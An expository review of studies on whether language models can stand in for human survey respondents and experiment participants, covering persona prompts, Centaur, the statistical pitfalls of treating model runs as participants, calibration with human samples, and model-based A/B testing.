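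| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of answers (human variance = 1) | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Part explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Part not explained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Effective dimensions of the 15 answers | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | | 0.28 | 0.26 |

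To measure how much of the variance the persona explains, Suchecki and Florès used ridge regression to predict each set of answers from the 31 facts, and tested the predictions on respondents left out of the fitting. Gemini's total variance is close to the human figure, so comparing totals alone would not reveal that the persona explains about 70 per cent of Gemini's variance, compared with 19 per cent for people.

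The models' answers also varied too much on some questions and too little on others. On whether children should learn obedience, the variance explained by the persona in both models was 1.2 times the entire human variance. On political interest, GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89 per cent of personas, compared with 33 per cent of people. A fifth of people said they were not at all interested, an answer the models almost never gave.

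Human answers look less predictable partly because they contain occasion noise, which no persona could explain. Suchecki and Florès had no repeated human answers, so they tried a range of assumptions about how much of the human variance is stable. If 60 per cent were stable, close to the figure for Twin-2K-500, the persona would explain 32 per cent of the stable part. The equivalent figure for GPT-5-mini is 88 per cent. For a typical question, noise could explain the whole gap only if it made up more than three quarters of the variance in people's answers.

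The number of *effective dimensions* summarises how strongly the answers to different questions are related. For n questions it equals

n / (1 + (n − 1) × average squared correlation between questions)

With 15 questions, the result is 15 if all the answers are unrelated and 1 if they all rise and fall together. The human figure of 9.67 implies a typical correlation of about 0.20 between the answers to two questions. The models' answers were too strongly correlated, with figures that imply 0.38 and 0.36.

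A model that gives everyone the typical answer for their profile would produce this pattern automatically. Suppose that respect for tradition explains a fifth of the variance in each of two opinions, and nothing else connects them. The two opinions then correlate at 0.2 among people, but at 1 in a model whose answers depend only on respect for tradition.

The *typical answer* in the table is the regression's estimate of what people with the same 31 characteristics say on average. Real people's answers correlate with it at only 0.44 because they also reflect much that the profile leaves out. The models follow it more closely, but they match the individual poorly. If a model's answer had nothing in common with the person's beyond the typical answer, the correlation between them would be roughly 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 for GPT-5-mini. The observed correlations are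 only 0.02 higher. (The check is rough, because all these figures are averages over 15 questions.)

Repeating the questions did not recover individual differences either. Suchecki and Florès put each question to GPT-5-mini three times for 1,000 of the personas. The variance between runs was 0.098, or 12 per cent of the 0.808 variance in people's answers that the profile leaves unexplained. The share ranged from about 5 per cent for life satisfaction to 32 per cent for loyalty to leaders. This randomness could at best imitate the part of the unexplained variance that comes from people answering differently on different occasions.

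### A judge working from cues

Suchecki and Florès explain these results by comparing the model to a judge who estimates something unseen from imperfect clues, as an employer might estimate diligence from a CV. In 1956 the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed comparing how well each clue, or *cue*, predicts the truth with how heavily the judge relies on it. Here the cues are the facts in the persona. The survey shows how well each fact predicts people's answers, and the model's answers show how much weight the model gives it.

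The weights differ most when a fact in the persona resembles the question. Suchecki and Florès divided the predictable variance among the 31 facts by averaging how much each fact improved the prediction when they added it to different combinations of the others. On personal responsibility for the climate, caring about nature accounted for 62 per cent of the predictable variance in GPT-5-mini's answers and 25 per cent in people's, where country mattered more. On reducing income differences, a belief in equal treatment accounted for 67 per cent in GPT-5-mini's answers and 14 per cent in people's. Over all 15 questions, country accounted for 32 per cent of the predictable variance in people's answers but 9 per cent in GPT-5-mini's.

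These are statistical associations, so Suchecki and Florès also changed the prompts. For each question, they removed the three most heavily weighted facts from 1,000 personas. The variance explained by the persona fell by about half, from 0.427 to 0.230. GPT-5-mini's answers also became more uniform, and the share of the most common answer rose from 45 to 55 per cent. In an earlier run, they removed only the top fact, and the second-ranked fact became the best predictor on 13 of the 15 questions. GPT-5-mini therefore switched to the next cue, and its answers gave no indication that information was missing.

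On a single question, the predictable variance in GPT-5-mini's answers was spread over the equivalent of about seven facts, compared with six for people, so "a few cues" is a slightly misleading summary. The narrowness probably comes from giving the same personal values heavy weight on many questions. The prompt may have encouraged this, because it always listed the values directly before the question and called every respondent a "consumer". Both models are also much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, but the paper advises against using them as twins of individuals.

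### Answers for ten people at once

Some researchers save time by asking a model to simulate many respondents in one request, which can further distort the relations between answers. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (Thomas Robinson, 2026) used 2,000 European Social Survey profiles from 20 countries. Two open models generated 19 answers per person, on topics such as trust, income and well-being, for either one or ten people per request. Robinson then compared the 171 within-country correlations between answers with those in the human data.

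| Source | Average size of a correlation | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.193 | |
| Qwen 3.8, one person per request | 0.360 | 0.183 |
| Qwen 3.8, ten people per request | 0.459 | 0.278 |
| Llama 3.3, one person per request | 0.355 | 0.187 |
| Llama 3.3, ten people per request | 0.596 | 0.415 |

Predicting a correlation of zero for every pair would give an average error of about 0.193. One-person requests barely improved on that, and ten-person requests were much worse. But with ten people per request, both models reproduced much of the order of the human relations, with a rank correlation of about 0.86 between simulated and human relations. A researcher could therefore learn which relations are likely to be stronger, but not how strong they are.

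To find out whether earlier answers caused the distortion, Robinson gave the models ten identical health profiles with answers already filled in for the first nine people. In one version, the heavier people sat for longer each day. In the other, the same weights and sitting times were paired so that the heavier people sat for less time. Over many runs, Qwen's answers for the tenth person's weight and sitting time correlated at 0.96 after the first version and −0.67 after the second. A simulated person's answers therefore depended heavily on who else was in the same request.

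Hiding the earlier answers from Qwen reduced the average error in the correlations for the tenth person from 0.367 to 0.197, but it made the distributions of single answers 8 to 11 per cent less accurate. This complicates Kuric and colleagues' finding that prompting for 20 participants at a time gave more realistic preferences than prompting with separate personas. A group prompt may suit researchers who need only the split on each question, but it may mislead those who want to know which opinions go together.

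### Relations without the right people

The order of relations can be roughly right even when a model's answers match those of individuals poorly. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, built each persona from one person's answers to a single psychological questionnaire and had three open models fill in a different one. They used 139 pairs of questionnaires, with 40 people per pair, and compared the results with a panel of 2,058 people.

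For each pair of questionnaires, the researchers calculated the correlation between the first and the second twice, once with people's real answers to the second and once with simulated answers. Across the 139 pairs, the simulated and human results had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.73 with each other and the same sign in 83 to 87 per cent of cases. But people's simulated scores on the second questionnaire correlated with their real scores at an average of only 0.15 to 0.21.

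The simulations reproduced the order of the correlations more accurately than their sizes. In the largest group of 75 loosely related questionnaire pairs, the human correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.37, and the models' average errors ranged from 0.19 to 0.30. Predicting zero for every pair would probably have given a smaller error, as in Robinson's data.

Some of the failure to match individuals is unavoidable. Suppose two questionnaires are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.3 among people, and a model simulates the second score using only a person's score on the first. If the simulated score follows the first score exactly, it correlates at 0.3 with the person's real second score, but at 1 with the first score. To lower the correlation with the first score to a realistic 0.3, the model has to add unrelated variation, which reduces the correlation with the real second score to 0.3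 × 0.3 = 0.09. When the input contains little information about a person, making the relations between questionnaires realistic makes predictions for individuals less accurate.

Llama 3.1 matched people better when it had more input. When Lee and Wang gave it a person's answers to all the other questionnaires, its scores correlated with the real ones at an average of 0.42 over 19 traits. For all three models, raising the temperature by 0.2 moved the simulated relations further from the human ones, and raising it by 0.4 moved them further still.

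### Stability and detail

The differences that personas create do at least persist across runs. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models personas with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms and had each persona complete a symptom questionnaire scored from 0 to 36. The average scores were 1, 19 and 29 respectively. Persona accounted for 92 per cent of the variance, while model choice, prompt wording and random variation between runs together accounted for less than 8 per cent.

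The share is this high partly because the three descriptions were so different, and it does not show that a model could distinguish people with similar symptoms. Stability also depended on how symptoms were measured. Over 18-turn conversations, the simulated people's questionnaire scores hardly changed. But when other language models rated the symptoms visible in the conversation, the ratings fell between the sixth and the last turn by 3.5 points for high-symptom personas and 2.4 for moderate ones. A persona may therefore fade from a model's behaviour in a long conversation even if its questionnaire answers stay consistent.

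Adding detail to a persona brings smaller and smaller gains. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, tested eleven models on party preference, immigration, religion and reactions to a Chinese company's share collapse. Accuracy for individuals rose with the number of facts in the profile but gradually levelled off. In the three survey tasks, which had between 76 and 200 facts per person, a fifth of the facts carried about half of the predictive information. (The calculation takes each fact separately, so it counts overlapping information more than once.)

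Wang and colleagues also found that more accurate predictions for individuals could come with a less accurate distribution for the population, the same trade-off between accuracy and realistic spread discussed earlier. If 70 per cent of a town supports car-free Sundays and the personas contain almost no relevant information, the most accurate prediction for each resident is yes, but together those predictions imply that the town is unanimous.

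### Centaur and the variety of strategies

Researchers can train a model on what people did instead of describing people to it. In Ahn and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning on survey answers widened the spread but made individual predictions worse. The best-known attempt with behavioural data is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 experiments. The training text contained each participant's whole session, choice by choice.

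They then tested how well Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data. For each prediction, its prompt contained the instructions and everything the participant had done so far. Centaur gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 64 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for Llama without this training and 57 per cent for established psychological models. However, Centaur could adapt to each person's earlier choices, while the psychological models, which are usually fitted to each person, used one set of parameters for all participants.

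Simulating a new participant is harder, because no human choices are available to guide the predictions. In an *open-loop* run, the model bases each choice on its own earlier choices and the feedback they produced. Binz and colleagues ran Centaur this way on the horizon task, in which players choose repeatedly between two options with uncertain rewards and have either few or many choices left. The spread of rewards was almost identical, with a standard deviation of 2.89 for Centaur and 2.90 for people. The average reward was 54.1 for Centaur and 52.8 for people.

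Binz and colleagues' main evidence about individual strategies comes from the two-step task. Players choose one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but occasionally lands on the other, and then look for treasure there. A *model-free* player tends to repeat any choice that led to treasure. A *model-based* player considers where each ship normally goes, and so may switch ships after finding treasure on an unusual flight. People use either strategy or a mix of the two. Centaur's runs included all three kinds of player, and their distribution had two peaks, as the human one did. They conclude that Centaur captures the distribution over a whole population as well as its average.

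Centaur can follow different strategies in different runs without being given a persona. Its early choices in a run shape its later ones, as earlier statements in an article shaped later ones in Andreas's invented encyclopedia, so a run that begins in a model-free way can continue that way. Such runs can reproduce the proportions of different strategies, but none of them corresponds to a particular person.

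### Predicting the next choice and playing the whole game

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, dispute that Centaur can simulate participants reliably. They argue that a model can predict each next choice well and still behave unlike a person when it makes the choices itself. Suppose a player makes 100 choices between two slot machines and switches only once, shortly after the better machine becomes the worse one. A model that always predicts that the player will repeat the last choice is correct for 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but it never switches when it plays by itself.

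Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on such a game, in which the rewards reversed after 50 of the 100 choices. Centaur predicted choices better than Llama without Centaur's training, but in open-loop runs it adapted only weakly to the reversal, and less realistically than Llama. In some of the 32 runs it kept choosing the first machine to the end, and in others it seemed to choose almost at random. These differences between runs don't suggest different human strategies for learning from rewards. The comparison data came from a simple learning formula rather than from people, so the test shows Centaur's failure to adapt more clearly than its distance from the human distribution.

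For the horizon task, Namazova and colleagues did have data from 31 people, and their conclusion seems to contradict Binz and colleagues'. People explore more when they have more choices left, then settle on the better option. Centaur's open-loop runs did not show this horizon effect or a comparable improvement. But Binz and colleagues compared total rewards and an overall measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues tracked how the share of best choices changed from one choice to the next. Both results can be correct, because runs can earn similar total rewards without changing over time as people do.

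In the third test, a card-sorting game outside Centaur's training data, players must discover a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur kept following old rules and lost track of correct ones much more often than people did. Other critics quoted by O'Grady (2025) in *Science* objected that Centaur could recall too many digits and respond at superhuman speed.

Namazova and colleagues did not repeat the two-step task, so their results do not overturn the finding about its two peaks. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a critique of Centaur as a theory of the mind, describes the match as close across model-free, mixed and model-based players, but objects that Centaur has no explicit mechanism for model-based choice. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. These objections matter less for simulation because, as Namazova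 and colleagues point out, a simulator can be useful without explaining anything, as long as its behaviour is realistic.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) partly answers the doubts about simulation. AI agents developed theories of how people choose between pairs of options, using 25 simulated participants from Centaur in each experiment. According to the paper's subtitle, theories from such data "can generalize to humans", but the measure in its ten held-out human experiments was the share of people who chose a given option in each pair. The results support using Centaur to find patterns in item averages, but they do not show whether the simulated participants differ from one another as people do.

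Centaur's original training data also contained little information about the participants. Binz and colleagues call individual differences a neglected part of Psych-101 and hope to add facts such as age and personality. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes using models like Centaur to simulate, for example, a 30-year-old with strong obsessive-compulsive traits. It also says that researchers must keep checking such simulators against new human data.

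### Following the same person from task to task

Psych-101 also does not link one person's choices across experiments, so a model cannot learn from it whether people who take risks with money also explore more in a game. For *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) collected data that could show this by giving each participant six of twelve tasks. They published the choices of 591 people and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another.

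The table covers people outside the training data and predictions from a different kind of task. The scores are average negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

| Task to predict | Centaur | Cross-Centaur |
|---|---|---|
| Learning which options pay best | 0.828 | 0.787 |
| Weighing risk, reward and delay | 0.802 | 0.720 |
| Working out categories and values | 0.875 | 0.809 |
| Sharing and cooperating | 1.204 | 1.160 |

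The improvement was consistent but modest. In the second row, the typical probability assigned to a person's actual choice rose from about 45 to 49 per cent. Some of Cross-Centaur's gain may have come from training on the same twelve tasks. But Asano and colleagues also changed the earlier behaviour in the prompt and found that the gains depended on that behaviour coming from the person whose choices were being predicted. This is direct evidence that training on linked data can teach a model something about how individuals differ. As with Centaur's main results, though, each prediction could also draw on the person's earlier choices in the task being predicted, so the scores do not show how Cross-Centaur would behave in an open-loop run.

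## How should a comparison be designed, and what can each result support?

Researchers should decide what they want to claim before designing the test, because a simulation can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Matching item means, matching response distributions and matching individual responses each support a different kind of claim. Claims about how opinions are related, or about the effect of a change, need other evidence.

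### What each kind of agreement can support

| Claim about | Evidence needed | Example of a use |
|---|---|---|
| Average opinion | Item-mean fidelity on similar items | Deciding which of two proposals to develop first |
| Disagreement, or the size of a minority | Distributional fidelity | Estimating how many strong objections a parking charge will attract |
| One particular person | Individual fidelity, scored after removing the item means | Inviting the residents keenest on car-free Sundays to help run them |
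| Links between opinions | Realistic correlations between items | Finding out whether supporters of car-free Sundays also accept a parking charge |
| The effect of a change | Agreement with effects in human experiments | Choosing between two leaflets about the charge |

Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, propose a similar scheme with four levels. The first two are location (the average) and dispersion (the spread). The third is response process, which is whether simulated answers shift with wording, question order and repetition as people's do. The fourth is structure (the relations between answers). They treat experimental effects as a separate check. Behaviour is another, because people often don't do what they say they will. For example, a council that wants to forecast income from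 a parking charge should test its model against what drivers have paid elsewhere rather than what they said in a survey.

A simulation can fail these tests by being more consistent than real people. In a 1991 experiment that Kutzner and colleagues cite, people rated their satisfaction with life in general and with one part of it. The two ratings correlated at 0.32 when the questions were asked in one order and at 0.67 in the other. If simulated people's answers did not depend on the order, a researcher could not use them to find out whether question order matters.

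Kutzner and colleagues want results for each relevant subgroup, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. Their four-level scheme is mainly for groups. A sample could pass all four levels even if its individual responses matched the wrong people, so they require any claim about an individual to be supported by separate data on that person.

### New people and new items

Most researchers want their results to apply to people they did not test. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) uses an invented trial of two cat foods to show how researchers can overestimate their evidence. The tester records 56 meals from seven cats over 28 days, and the cats eat somewhat more of the second recipe. Because each cat has its own appetite and tastes, these 56 meals are much weaker evidence about cats in general than one meal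 each from 56 cats.

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark warned that the same applies to words and sentences. If an experiment finds that people read one kind of word faster, the cause may be peculiarities of the few words it used. To generalise to new words as well as new readers, the analysis has to treat both as samples. The modern method is a model with *crossed random effects*. The effects are "random" because other people and other items could have been in the study, and "crossed" because the same people respond to the same items. For an experiment with two conditions, the model is

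yₚᵢ = μ + βxᵢ + θₚ + δₚxᵢ + τᵢ + eₚᵢ

where x is 0 for items in the first condition and 1 for items in the second. The average effect of the condition is β. Person p has a general level θ and responds to the condition by δ more or less than average. The peculiarity of item i is τ, and e is whatever remains.

Suppose the council wants to know whether residents turn against proposals that disadvantage drivers. It asks n residents about m proposals of each kind. The variance of its estimate of β is

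2 × variance of τ / m + variance of δ / n + 2 × variance of e / (n × m)

Only the last two terms shrink as more residents take part. If the standard deviations of τ, δ and e are 10, 10 and 20 points, the standard error with five proposals of each kind and 50 residents is 6.7 points. Increasing the number of residents to 5,000 lowers it only to 6.3, while using 20 proposals of each kind with the original 50 residents lowers it to 3.6. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) also stresses that recruiting more participants does not remove the problem.

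Clark's warning applies to anyone who tests a language model on a few dozen questions and then relies on it for others, but not to the council if it cares only about the proposals on its list. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, add that a model's good results on questions from its training data are weak evidence of how it will do on new ones.

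### Why model runs are not participants

Putting people and model runs into one analysis, with each run as a "participant", can make the human average look more precise than it is. Suppose 50 residents have general levels with a variance of 200, and 50 runs come from one model with one prompt. The runs have no lasting differences in level, so the variance of their levels is zero. A standard mixed model estimates a single variance for all 100 participants, which would be about 100 and wrong for both groups. The part of the human average's standard error that comes from sampling residents would then come out as 1.4 points instead of 2.

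Even with separate variances, the analysis would misdescribe the sample. Results from the residents generalise to other residents of the town, while results from the runs generalise to further runs of the same model with the same prompt, because even a thousand runs are repeated observations of one subject.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* distinguishes a single response from the *experimental unit*, the smallest thing that researchers sample or manipulate independently. In a comparison of several models, the unit is the model, so a thousand runs of each of five models give a sample of five for any claim about language models in general. Persona prompts add a real sample of descriptions, but runs with the same description are still not independent of one another.

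A cleaner analysis counts only people as participants and treats the model's average answer to an item as a property of that item, as researchers already do with word frequency. Extra model runs then make each item's prediction more precise without increasing the number of people or items.

### What a thousand runs measure

A thousand runs measure the model's average very precisely, but the model's average may be far from the human one. For a single item,

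squared error = (model's true mean − human mean)² + variance between runs / number of runs

More runs reduce only the second term. The digital twins' average gap in the mega-study was 0.352 of a human standard deviation, which is 0.124 of the human variance when squared. The average of n people has a squared error of 1/n of the human variance, so the average of about eight people would be as accurate as the model. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) round this to ten in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, another version of their report on the mega-study.

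The table assumes that the model's answers have 63 per cent of the human spread, as GPT-4.1's typically did in the mega-study. Errors are in units of the human variance.

| Answers averaged | Squared error, model | Squared error, people | People who would match the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.164 | 0.100 | 6 |
| 100 | 0.128 | 0.010 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 0.124 | 0.001 | 8 |
| No limit | 0.124 | 0 | 8 |

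A thousand runs would give an average with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.04 standard deviations on either side, but that average would still be wrong by 0.35. The figure of eight is also slightly too high. The gap was larger for some outcomes than for others, and squaring gives the large gaps more weight, so the average squared error was above 0.124.

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, propose a method for choosing how many simulated answers to use. In their illustration, 40 per cent of people would answer a question correctly, but the model answers correctly 60 per cent of the time. With up to six simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful, and from about 18 onwards it is so narrow that it excludes the true figure. To choose a number in between, Huang and colleagues use similar questions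 for which they have human answers. They increase the number of simulated answers and stop just before the intervals miss the human average too often.

For yes-or-no questions, the chosen number estimates how many people the model is worth, once it is adjusted for how much the intervals are widened. The paper compares the model to a call centre with a small hidden staff. Calling a thousand times reveals exactly what the staff think, but they are still a small sample of the public. The estimate varied considerably between models and subjects, so the mega-study's figure of eight is not a constant.

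### A test protocol, step by step

A full comparison, suitable for any claim in the first table except one about the effect of a change, could go as follows:

1. Write down the claim, the people and the kind of items it covers, and the largest acceptable error.
2. Draw many items of that kind and set some aside. Use the others to choose the model, prompt and temperature, and calculate the final scores on the held-out items only.
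3. Have the same people answer all the items. If there are too many, give each person a random selection that overlaps with other people's.
4. Ask at least some of the people again a few weeks later.
5. Run the model several times for each combination of persona and item, in separate calls. Save the prompts, raw answers, settings, model version and date.
6. For people and for the model, divide the variance of each item into a part within respondents and a part between them.
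7. Compare the predictions with an item-mean baseline calculated from other people's answers, and with the same model given only demographic facts.
8. Shuffle the predictions among people and score them again.
9. Compare the correlations between items in the real and simulated data.

In step 6, the covariance between people's first and second answers estimates the variance between them. If the answers to an item have a variance of 400 and a covariance of 240, the remaining 160 is within people. For the model, the variance of the persona averages still contains some randomness from the runs, which has to come off:

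variance between personas = variance of persona averages − variance between runs / runs per persona

Suppose the model has five runs per persona, a variance of 340 between runs of the same persona and a variance of 128 between persona averages. The variance between personas is then 128 − 340/5 = 60. The total variance is 340 + 60 = 400, the same as the human total, but only 15 per cent of it lies between personas, whereas 60 per cent of the human variance lies between people.

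Repeated human answers also show how consistent a simulated person should be. Without them, a researcher could mistake excessive consistency for success. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven tests on nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. When a personality questionnaire repeated an item, people gave the same answer about 73 per cent of the time. Qwen did so 54 per cent of the time and Gemma 99 per cent. Seven of the nine models were more consistent than people.

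Shuffling in step 8 should stay within each item and experimental condition, so that differences in wording are not mistaken for information about individuals. A stricter version swaps predictions only between people of the same age, sex and politics. If the score still falls, the simulation contains information about people beyond those three traits.

Step 9 needs its own test because a sample can match the human distribution for each item and still get the correlations wrong. Chidichimo and colleagues built a control sample without a language model, by drawing each answer separately from the human distribution for its item. It reproduced the items' distributions closely, but its correlations between personality traits were wrong by 0.170 on average. A second control, which roughly preserved the relations between items, was wrong by only 0.040. No test that the first control passes can support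 a claim about which opinions go together.

The raw answers in step 5 can reveal failures that a score would hide. When asked to rate how well the phrase "Tell the truth" described a person, Gemma gave no rating in 478 of 512 attempts and instead asked for a phrase to rate. Chidichimo and colleagues report such failures separately and do not combine the tests into one mark. A single mark would not show that Qwen had the smallest error in the distributions of answers to one set of personality items but contradicted itself on another set 24 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for people.

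### Correcting a model with human answers

Few researchers who use simulated participants test them this thoroughly. Hullman and colleagues describe a common shortcut, *heuristic validation*, in which researchers show that a model reproduces some human results and then trust it on related questions. They accept this for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis, because small errors can distort a conclusion if they are related to a variable in the analysis. Suppose half the town drives, and a model overestimates drivers' support for the parking charge by 5 points and underestimates everyone else's by 5. The model gets the town's average right but the difference between the groups wrong by 10 points.

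An analysis of a model's labels can be misleading even when the labels are highly accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which 90 per cent of a model's labels were correct, but the 95 per cent confidence intervals from an analysis of those labels contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. To show that a model's errors are harmless in a particular analysis, a researcher would need the human answers that the model was meant to replace.

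Hullman and colleagues recommend *statistical calibration*, which combines a smaller human sample with many simulated answers. In one version, prediction-powered inference, the estimate of an average is

human average − λ × (simulated average for the people asked − simulated average for everyone)

For example, the council might ask 100 randomly chosen residents about car-free Sundays and get an average of 52. Their digital twins average 60, and twins of the whole town average 58. The model's answers are about 8 points too high, but this error is in both simulated averages and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The remaining 2-point difference suggests that the 100 residents are slightly keener than the town, so the estimate for the town drops from 52 to 50 with λ = 1, or to 51.4 with λ = 0.3.

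The best λ depends on how well the twins' answers track differences between people. If r is the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the human answers, and the simulated sample is very large, the best λ makes an estimate from n human answers as precise as one from n / (1 − r²) human answers alone. At the mega-study's correlation of about 0.2, 100 answers give the precision of 104. Reaching the precision of 200 would take a correlation of 0.71. If r = 0.2 and the twins' answers have 63 per cent of the human spread, setting λ = 1 would increase the variance of the estimate by about 14 per cent compared with using the human answers alone. How well the twins match individuals therefore matters even to a researcher who only wants an average, once human answers are available to remove the model's bias.

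The gains in practice have been modest. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones was equivalent to having at most 11,275 human decisions. In two large social surveys, the gain was up to 14 per cent. A gain of that size could matter in an expensive health trial, but in a cheap online survey it may be easier to ask a few more people. Calibration helps far more when a researcher would otherwise have used the model alone. Kutzner and colleagues cite work by Krsteski and colleagues in which population estimates based only on simulated answers had a bias of 24 to 86 per cent, and correction with a small human sample reduced it to below 5 per cent.

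### Experiments on a model instead of on users

Companies often run *A/B tests*, in which they show two versions of a page or headline to randomly chosen groups of users and compare the results. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) ask when a model could replace the users. They treat the model's prediction as a *surrogate* for the human result, like a blood test that stands in for a patient's later health. A researcher uses past experiments with real users to learn what human result usually goes with each prediction, then uses that relationship to convert predictions for a new experiment into estimates of the human result.

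This works under two conditions. *Surrogacy* requires that, once the prediction and the user's background are known, knowing which version the user saw doesn't help predict the result any further. It would fail if a photograph on one of the council's leaflets persuaded residents but the model received only the text. *Comparability* requires that the conversion learned from past experiments still holds in the new one. The model doesn't have to imitate people perfectly to meet both conditions, because the conversion can correct predictions that are consistently too high or too low.

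Persson and colleagues tried this on a public archive of headline tests from the website Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini's raw predictions recovered only 39 per cent of the effect on real clicks. According to Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a straight-line conversion of these predictions still missed the human effect by 3.8 standard errors, while more flexible machine-learning methods came within sampling error. Averaging several predictions for each case also helps, because the randomness in a single draw makes effects look smaller, but even unlimited draws would show only the effect on the model.

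GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and a stronger one might need less correction. A harder problem is that nobody can check the two conditions for a new kind of change without testing it on people. Headlines are a favourable case because there are thousands of similar past experiments and the treatment is entirely text. Persson and colleagues conclude that the assumptions are hardest to defend where a simulation would be most useful.

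### The case for pilots and averages

Simulation can still be used in the early stages of a study. Spotify suggests using predictions to discard weak ideas before they reach a real experiment. Hullman and colleagues see less risk in this use because a human study follows, and they note that small human pilots are unreliable too. For a question nobody has been asked yet, a simulated average that is as informative as eight people's answers compares reasonably well with a pilot that asks a handful of colleagues.

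Defenders can also cite good results on experimental effects. Hullman and colleagues describe two large comparisons, one of 156 experiments and one of 70. The sizes of simulated and human effects correlated at roughly 0.5 in the first and 0.85 in the second. The models overestimated the effects on average, the opposite of the error with Upworthy's headlines, so no single correction factor would correct both errors. But a researcher who only wants to rank several versions of a leaflet does not need accurate effect sizes.

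Statistical significance is a much worse guide than rank. In the larger comparison, models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects that people had shown, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that were not significant in people. Suppose one model had both rates and 10 of 100 possible leaflets really worked. It would select 8 of those 10 and 75 of the other 90, so about one selected leaflet in ten would work, the same as for leaflets picked at random. (These are the highest rates for any model, and some of the effects that were not significant in people may have been real but small.)

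Kutzner and colleagues require more evidence for pilots than Hullman and colleagues do. Even for exploratory work, they want the average, spread and response process checked against people in each relevant subgroup. To replace a human sample in a comparison, they also require evidence on structure and experimental effects, plus some human answers for correction. For forecasting, they require a test against real behaviour. The requirements for replacement and forecasting are reasonable, but those for pilots seem too strict when the only decision is which versions to test on people first, since the checks could take more work than the pilot saves. The main risk in that case is missing a good version. If the council simulates responses to 20 leaflets and tests the best three on residents, it will discover if the model overrated one of those three, but it will never test a good leaflet that the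 model ranked fifteenth.
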